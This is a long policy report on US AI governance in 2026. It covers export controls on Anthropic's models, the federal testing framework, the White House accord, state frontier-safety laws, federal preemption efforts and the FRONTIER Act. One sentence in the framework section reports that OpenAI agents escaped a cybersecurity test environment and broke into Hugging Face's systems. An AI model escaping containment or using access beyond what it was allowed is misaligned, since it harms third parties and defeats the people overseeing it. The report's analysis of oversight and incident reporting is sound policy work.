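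Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The bureau can impose this requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without notice and comment, as Lawfare notes.

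The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. It is much less clear whether answering a foreigner's prompt releases any technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau, in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power.

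Commerce could answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its responses, a method called *distillation*. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software, where engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from the version a computer runs. The regulations do not count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export, so the chance of copying is a weak basis for control. The letter also covered every foreign national, while the regulation cited as its second legal ground concerns only particular countries.

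An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had by then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards.

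The government handled OpenAI differently. On 26 June the company announced its GPT-5.6 models but limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company did this at the government's request and does not want such a process to become the long-term default. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July.

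OpenAI described the delay as voluntary, and the government cited no legal power to require it. But the request came two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had reason to think that refusing might bring a similar letter. Perez instead traces the government's leverage to the 2024 testing agreements.

### What the agencies built by the deadlines

Executive Order 14409 set a deadline of 2 July for several tasks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to issue directives on defending civilian government systems. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Anthropic promised on 30 June to take part in the clearinghouse. A week after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service warned that the clearinghouse's funding was unclear, because the order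 relied on existing appropriations and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

Agencies do not always carry out executive orders. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of public records that could verify that agencies had implemented fewer than 40% of 45 earlier federal requirements on AI. Agencies may have carried out some of the others without leaving a public record.

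The framework for testing models was due on 1 August. A White House official said it was finished on time but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. They could not photograph or scan the document, and the White House did not plan to publish it.

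Outsiders know about the framework from people briefed on the meetings, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that it would mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, the August deadline produced a more formal version of the existing testing.

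In July, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reported that the final framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly when they involve unreleased models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also accepted independent outside audits and oversight by their boards.

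The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Since the accord creates no legal duty, a company can abandon it without waiting for a president to revoke anything. How long it lasts in practice depends on whether the signatories think breaking it would hurt them more than keeping it.

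On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as far as the law allows. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days to report on the technology's opportunities and risks, so the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. None of these steps gives an agency power to stop a release.

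### Speed and predictability

One reading of these events is that executive policy can respond quickly to changes in the technology. Trump signed his order about two months after Anthropic previewed the Mythos model. Commerce withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release and lifted the controls within three weeks, after the company changed its safeguards. Congress had not given any agency a dedicated power to stop an AI release. An administration that had promised to remove barriers to AI changed course because of a new capability, without an election or a new law.

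The government could move quickly partly because of work by earlier officials. When it wanted to assess Fable 5's safeguards, it already had an office with trained staff and a working relationship with the developer, both dating from 2024. If Lutnick had closed the institute in 2025, the government would have had to find testers elsewhere or act with less technical advice. The fast process also let the companies influence the outcome quickly, as the cut from 90 days to 30 suggests.

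The other reading is that neither companies nor agencies can plan around such policy. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down, according to a news report that Perez cites. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised the company's customers to find every internal tool that used the models, identify which foreign nationals had access, and prepare substitutes. The firm recommended the same precautions for other advanced models in case the government restricted those too.

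The framework has made planning only somewhat easier. A developer now knows that the government may want 30 days with a new model, but the cyber threshold is classified and companies outside the August meeting have not seen the terms. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that officials could widen or narrow the reviews without public notice. Levi and colleagues warn that companies that decline to take part may find it harder to win government contracts. Agencies also face uncertainty. NIST housed the government's main testing programme, but the decision on which models to cover then went to the NSA.

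The evidence supports both readings, but the second needs qualifying because a statute that leaves officials wide discretion can be as hard to plan around as an executive order. The most disruptive step, the letter to Anthropic, cited as its authority a 2018 statute and regulations that had gone through the usual legal process. Companies could not foresee it because Commerce applied old, broad powers to a situation they had never covered. Both developers asked for something more regular. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases, while Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that a statute set a transparent and fair procedure.

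### The Canadian comparison

Executive measures can also be stable, as one in Canada has been. In 2019 the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Before a department uses software to make or support a decision about someone, such as whether to grant a benefit, it must rate the likely impact on a four-level scale and publish the assessment. Higher ratings bring stricter requirements, including more human involvement. The government has revised the directive several times but kept it in force through 2025.

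Canada's attempt to legislate failed. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have placed duties on companies that build or supply "high-impact" AI systems. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced he would resign and had Parliament suspended, which ended the bill. The duties on companies therefore never took effect, though departments still had to follow the directive.

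This comparison does not show that directives outlast statutes, because the directive is in force and the bill never became law. The Liberal Party also governed Canada throughout these years, so the directive has not faced a new government that opposed it. The directive has a legal basis in the Financial Administration Act, which gives the Treasury Board its power over departments. Perhaps most important, it regulates the government's own work, so no company had a strong reason to campaign for its repeal.

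Most of the American rules on agencies' own use of AI likewise survived the change of president in 2025. The oldest, a requirement that agencies list their uses of AI, dates from December 2020, during Trump's first term. Gaikwad and colleagues found that the lists survived every later change of policy. Protections for individuals were less stable. The budget office's April 2025 memo kept the right to appeal but removed the duties to tell people when AI affected a decision about them and to let them opt out, which the previous memo had added a year earlier.

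## State AI safety laws and federal attempts to override them

Federal testing of unreleased AI models is voluntary. Binding safety duties on developers come from statutes passed by California, New York and Illinois, which cover *frontier models*, meaning models at or near the highest level of capability. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York had already begun to regulate these developers when President Trump issued his voluntary federal framework in June 2026.

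The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI development and has tried to stop it through Congress, the courts, federal grants and direct pressure on state legislators. By late November 2026, none of its main attempts had become a federal statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### What the three laws require

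Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the main duties of large developers are to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The act also protects employees who report safety violations. The safety frameworks must cover catastrophes such as a biological weapons attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

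New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties. Developers will report incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the act, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither of the other two laws requires this. The auditor reviews whether a company complies with its own policies, so a company with less demanding policies would face an easier audit.

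| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

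The heaviest duties in each law fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Before 1 January 2027, only California's law binds anyone. None of the three laws has yet been tested by a governor or legislature that opposed it, so it is still unknown how well they will last in practice.

### How the 10^26 threshold moved into state law

President Biden's 2023 executive order applied its reporting requirement to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". California and New York define a frontier model with the same number and almost the same words, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. In January 2026 a Republican legislator in Utah used the number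 in a bill. That bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), differs only in covering models trained with "at least" 10^26 operations.

State legislators began using the threshold well before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California legislators included it in a 2024 bill, the earlier SB 1047, which also required that the training run cost more than $100 million. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with the same two tests, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Both states later dropped the cost test and used revenue to decide which companies have the heaviest duties.

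California and New York also changed how the threshold works by counting the computation used for later fine-tuning and other material changes as well as the original training run. Biden's number was provisional, but California's is set by statute, so changing it normally takes another vote of the legislature. That could be a problem if the number becomes outdated.

The definition in Biden's order survived the revocation better than the reporting duty attached to it. The order required companies to report to the federal government, whereas state law requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to state offices. These duties overlap, but no state law restores the regular federal survey that the Commerce Department had proposed.

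### What it cost to pass them

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a covered model and to be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to hire outside auditors each year. Both houses passed it by wide margins. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that the bill singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

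Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built those findings into SB 53 the next month, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final text had no shutdown requirement, no ban on risky releases and no compulsory audit. The bill passed its last Senate vote by 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

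New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, got the RAISE Act amended without vetoing it. The legislature passed the act in June 2025. When she signed it in December, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what the legislature had passed, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports. They also delayed enforcement until 2027.

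Democrats controlled both houses and the governorship in each state, so the main obstacle was a possible veto by a governor from the sponsors' own party. Supporters gave up the strictest duties to get a signature. They also lost time, since no frontier AI law bound any developer in California until sixteen months after the legislature first passed one.

Illinois's SB 315 suggests that these concessions need not be permanent. Its audit requirement resembles one that California had dropped, but the bill passed the Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to AnIntent, a blog that cites NBC News for the votes. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act was modelled in significant part on the laws of California and New York. Its sponsors could therefore add one demanding duty to a text that two governors had already accepted.

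### The moratorium that failed in the Senate

*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. House Republicans tried to do the latter in 2025 by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

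The budget bill was exempt from the 60-vote rule for ending debate, so Republicans could have kept the moratorium with their own majority. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, played a key role in stopping it, according to the Associated Press article *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

House leaders tried again to override state AI laws later that year, this time through the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Michael Kleinman criticised the attempt in a guest commentary, *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that this attempt also failed.

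### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It repealed no state law, but it told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their own grants. The order also directed the chairmen of two independent regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission. The first was to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The second was to issue a policy statement on how an existing federal statute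 preempts some state AI laws.

A president cannot override state AI laws by executive order alone, because an order binds federal officials, while a state law gets its authority from the state's legislature. Overriding a state law requires a federal statute, or an agency rule within powers that Congress has delegated. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised companies a week after Trump signed the order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had criticised Biden's order, also said that the power to preempt state laws lies with Congress, in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

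A lawsuit can overturn a state law only if a judge finds a legal defect in it, and conflict with the president's policy is not one. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the order suggests two grounds for the task force's lawsuits. The first is that a state law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pigs. The second is that a state law conflicts with existing federal regulations. This is hard to argue against the frontier laws, because the federal testing framework is voluntary and sets no rule that a state could contradict.

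The FTC route has also moved slowly. The order gave the commission 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". On 1 July 2026, more than three months after that deadline, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the statement becomes final, a court could reject the commission's reading of the statute. The theory targets laws against discrimination by algorithms, and it is hard to see how publishing a safety framework would make a model's outputs deceptive.

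### Broadband money as leverage

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment Program in 2021. Trump's order sought to exclude states with certain AI laws from the program's "non-deployment" money, which pays for expenses such as digital skills training rather than new networks. Courts let Congress attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clearly stated and related to the grant's purpose. A president can apply only the conditions that a statute allows, so Trump's order limited the exclusion to what federal law permits.

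The threat to withhold broadband money lost some of its force because no state could spend the money anyway. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that about $21 billion remained after the states had planned their networks, but that at the end of September 2026 Commerce had still not issued guidance on using it for anything other than building networks. Michigan's broadband office had more than half a billion dollars waiting and could not draw up budgets or hire staff for it, according to KMUW's *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects* (2026). The delay affected states with and without AI laws, so it gave legislators little reason to repeal one. In June 2026 the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had withheld money over a state AI law.

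A related dispute shows how a state might respond if the condition takes effect. Federal grant terms from November 2025 restrict states from enforcing certain laws on broadband prices and net neutrality against companies that receive BEAD money. Consumer groups urged Newsom to refuse $1.42 billion unless the federal government removed this term (Keith, 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*). California instead accepted the funding, disputed the conditions and said it still wanted to enforce its rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). A court may eventually have to decide whether California can accept the money and still enforce those rules.

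### Colorado's law

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state statute on algorithmic discrimination, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). It would have required developers of "high-risk" systems for decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and health care to disclose information and reduce the risk of bias. The law does not deal with catastrophic risks, but its history is relevant to any AI statute passed before the legislature has settled the details.

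The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026. The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions suggests that the legislators may have been anticipating federal pressure. The postponement came after the Senate had rejected the moratorium and more than three months before Executive Order 14365, so the order cannot have caused it.

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI law in court on 9 April 2026, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups while exempting some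 discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument would not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not regulate how models treat protected groups.

Colorado changed the law before any court ruled on these claims. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, based mainly on giving people notice. It drops mandatory bias audits and moves the effective date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). EPIC objected that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

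The federal lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but the law already had few firm defenders in the state government. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that Attorney General Phil Weiser, who had to defend the law, was already sceptical of it. SB 24-205 remained law for two years without its main duties taking effect. The procedure for repealing a statute protects it from opponents who lack the votes, but the Colorado legislature that had passed the law also had the votes to weaken it. The long wait before the duties were due to begin also gave companies time to ask for changes before anyone had built a compliance system around those duties.

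### The White House and Utah's HB 286

Utah's HB 286, from the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, had much in common with SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report safety incidents to the state. The bill defined catastrophic risks as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. It would also have required a second plan, on protecting children, for chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January 2026 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

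On 12 February the White House sent the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate a memo opposing the state's HB 286. The one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. It cites no law that Utah would have broken. The bill never received a final vote, and on 6 March the House filed it among the bills that had not passed (BillTrack50 (2026)).

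House members put the bill on hold on 5 February, a week before the date on the memo, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), so the memo may not have been what stopped it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the White House helped stop the bill. The White House may have objected privately before the hold, or the bill may have had other problems. At the least, the memo gave legislators in the president's party a reason not to revive it.

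Other Republicans resisted. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that Governor Spencer Cox said regulation "should be left to the states". Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reported that more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, pointing out that Executive Order 14365 made an exception for child safety. But the exception only limits what Trump's advisers may ask Congress to preempt and does not stop the White House from opposing a bill. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so he can try again from the Senate in 2027.

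This kind of pressure works best on a bill that has not yet passed, because a few hesitant legislators can let it expire. To undo SB 53 the same way, the White House would have to persuade the Democratic majorities in California's legislature to repeal their own law. The pressure did not deter legislators nationally either. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press in June that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans.

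### The argument over a patchwork

The industry's main objection to state laws is that companies would have to comply with up to 50 sets of rules. Executive Order 14365 makes this argument and adds that the burden is heaviest for start-ups. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that federal preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

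Supporters of the frontier laws reply that the states are building a common standard because Congress has not. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). When he signed SB 315, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for the rest of the country, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws have in effect set a national standard.

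On frontier safety, the states have the stronger side of this argument so far. Their laws share definitions and revenue tests, New York rewrote its act to match California's, and the $500 million revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties. The objection is stronger for the many other state laws, on subjects such as hiring and chatbots, where the rules vary more. It could also grow stronger for frontier models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already counts SB 315 as part of a patchwork, and a fourth state could add a duty that conflicts with the first three states' laws.

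A national standard set by three states also raises a question of legitimacy, because voters in states such as Texas and Florida have no say in it. The White House's March 2026 legislative proposal would settle this by having Congress bar states from regulating AI development, while letting them keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026)).

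Similar laws in several states offer some protection against repeal, because if one state repealed its law, developers would still have to follow the others. Congress, however, could displace all of them with one statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would in its original form bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, though one of its two sponsors now wants to spare state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, expects preemption to become harder the longer Congress waits, as more states adopt their own laws.

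## Attempts in Congress at a federal AI safety statute

Congress has not passed a statute on the safety of frontier models. The most detailed bipartisan attempt is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that began as part of a larger draft in June 2026. Its clause on state law has changed twice since then, and the bill may lose its main Republican sponsor because of the latest change.

### The Great American AI Act draft

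On 4 June 2026, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

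The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. Licensed auditors would have checked compliance every six months. The draft would also have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the statutory basis it lacks and $300 million over three years, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports.

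In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. This was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, but it would have covered the three state frontier laws. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" those laws, but Roll Call could not tell how that differed in practice from preempting them.

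The audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years too, unless Congress renewed them. Such a *sunset clause* reverses the usual advantage of a statute, because opponents only have to block a renewal instead of passing a repeal. If Congress had passed the draft in 2027, its safety duties would have needed renewal in 2030, under the next president.

Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticised its preemption clause. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, also reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One co-chair, Ted Lieu, had earlier led a bipartisan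 AI task force with Obernolte. The commission announced its opposition within hours of the release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

Safety groups liked parts of the draft but thought it conceded too much. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the existing floor of state protection into a federal ceiling. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted the industry would "weaponize" the clause in court to get other state laws struck down, according to Broadband Breakfast.

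That fear was reasonable, because developing a model is hard to separate from using it. If a state forbade chatbots to encourage self-harm, for example, a company might be able to comply only by training its model differently, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. The draft preserved state authority over anything that happens once a model is deployed, but judges would have had to decide where that authority ended.

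### What the FRONTIER Act would require

As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into several. Eleven of these bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with the same four colleagues. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the bill's original sponsors.

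The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets more duties for larger developers, with each size level adding to the duties of the one below.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
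| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from models used internally |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

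The spending test would cover some companies that the state laws largely exempt. A new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells little can train a dangerous model while staying far below the states' $500 million revenue threshold.

The yearly audit would check whether a developer follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. The verification organisation would judge whether the framework is good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of each. The bill does not explain how to measure the benefits or the risks. Verification organisations would propose their own methods when applying for a licence, and would have to report on each client at least every six months.

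The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

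Anthropic had asked for a procedure like this after Commerce forced it to withdraw two models in June. The bill would require written reasons, conditions for lifting an order and eventual court review. But a court could block a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose several weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the facts justified the order.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have stopped Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, which was based on export controls. Commerce could argue that a national security risk is a different ground from an imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration that wanted to avoid hearings and written findings would have a reason to make the same argument.

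### Who would enforce it

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license the verification organisations. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote. The attorney general could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opted to receive the incident reports could sue for the same penalties, unless the federal government sued over the same violations.

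The bill itself would require developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor, starting a year after enactment. If a later administration lost interest in enforcing these requirements, a single state attorney general could still take a developer to court.

The strictest duty, which requires the largest developers to have a verification organisation, is much less secure. It would begin only one year after the under secretary first licensed an organisation with room for clients, so an under secretary who never granted a licence would prevent it from starting without repealing anything. The bill orders the under secretary to issue licensing rules within 180 days, but agencies often miss such deadlines, and licensing an applicant would still require finding its whole plan adequate. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registration, so the rest of the work would depend on money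 from Congress.

The under secretary could also raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but only Congress could lower them.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The FRONTIER Act dropped the draft's three-year limit on preemption and narrowed what would be preempted. Section 9(b) would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies and people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own use of AI.

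The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws already in force. California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it has bound developers since January 2026. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office makes the sponsors' intention clear by naming SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets.

The bill sets no separate start date for preemption, so preemption would presumably begin on enactment. The first federal frameworks and audits would not be due until a year later. During that year, developers could be free of the state duties without yet having to meet the federal ones.

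On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version with *floor preemption*, under which the federal law would displace only state laws that protect people less. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audit duties covering *recursive self-improvement*, meaning the use of AI to develop more AI largely without people. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

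None of the bill's sponsors appears to have formally withdrawn. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But they had signed on to a bill that would have replaced the state laws, and some Republicans may see a federal minimum that states could exceed as a different deal.

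A federal floor that allowed stricter state laws would make the duties more durable. If a hostile administration neglected the federal law, the stricter state laws would still apply, and state offices would already be enforcing them. Under the July version, states could have enforced only the federal duties in the areas it covers. If Congress later repealed the federal law, states could enforce their own laws again, but by then they might have closed the offices or lost the staff that enforced them.

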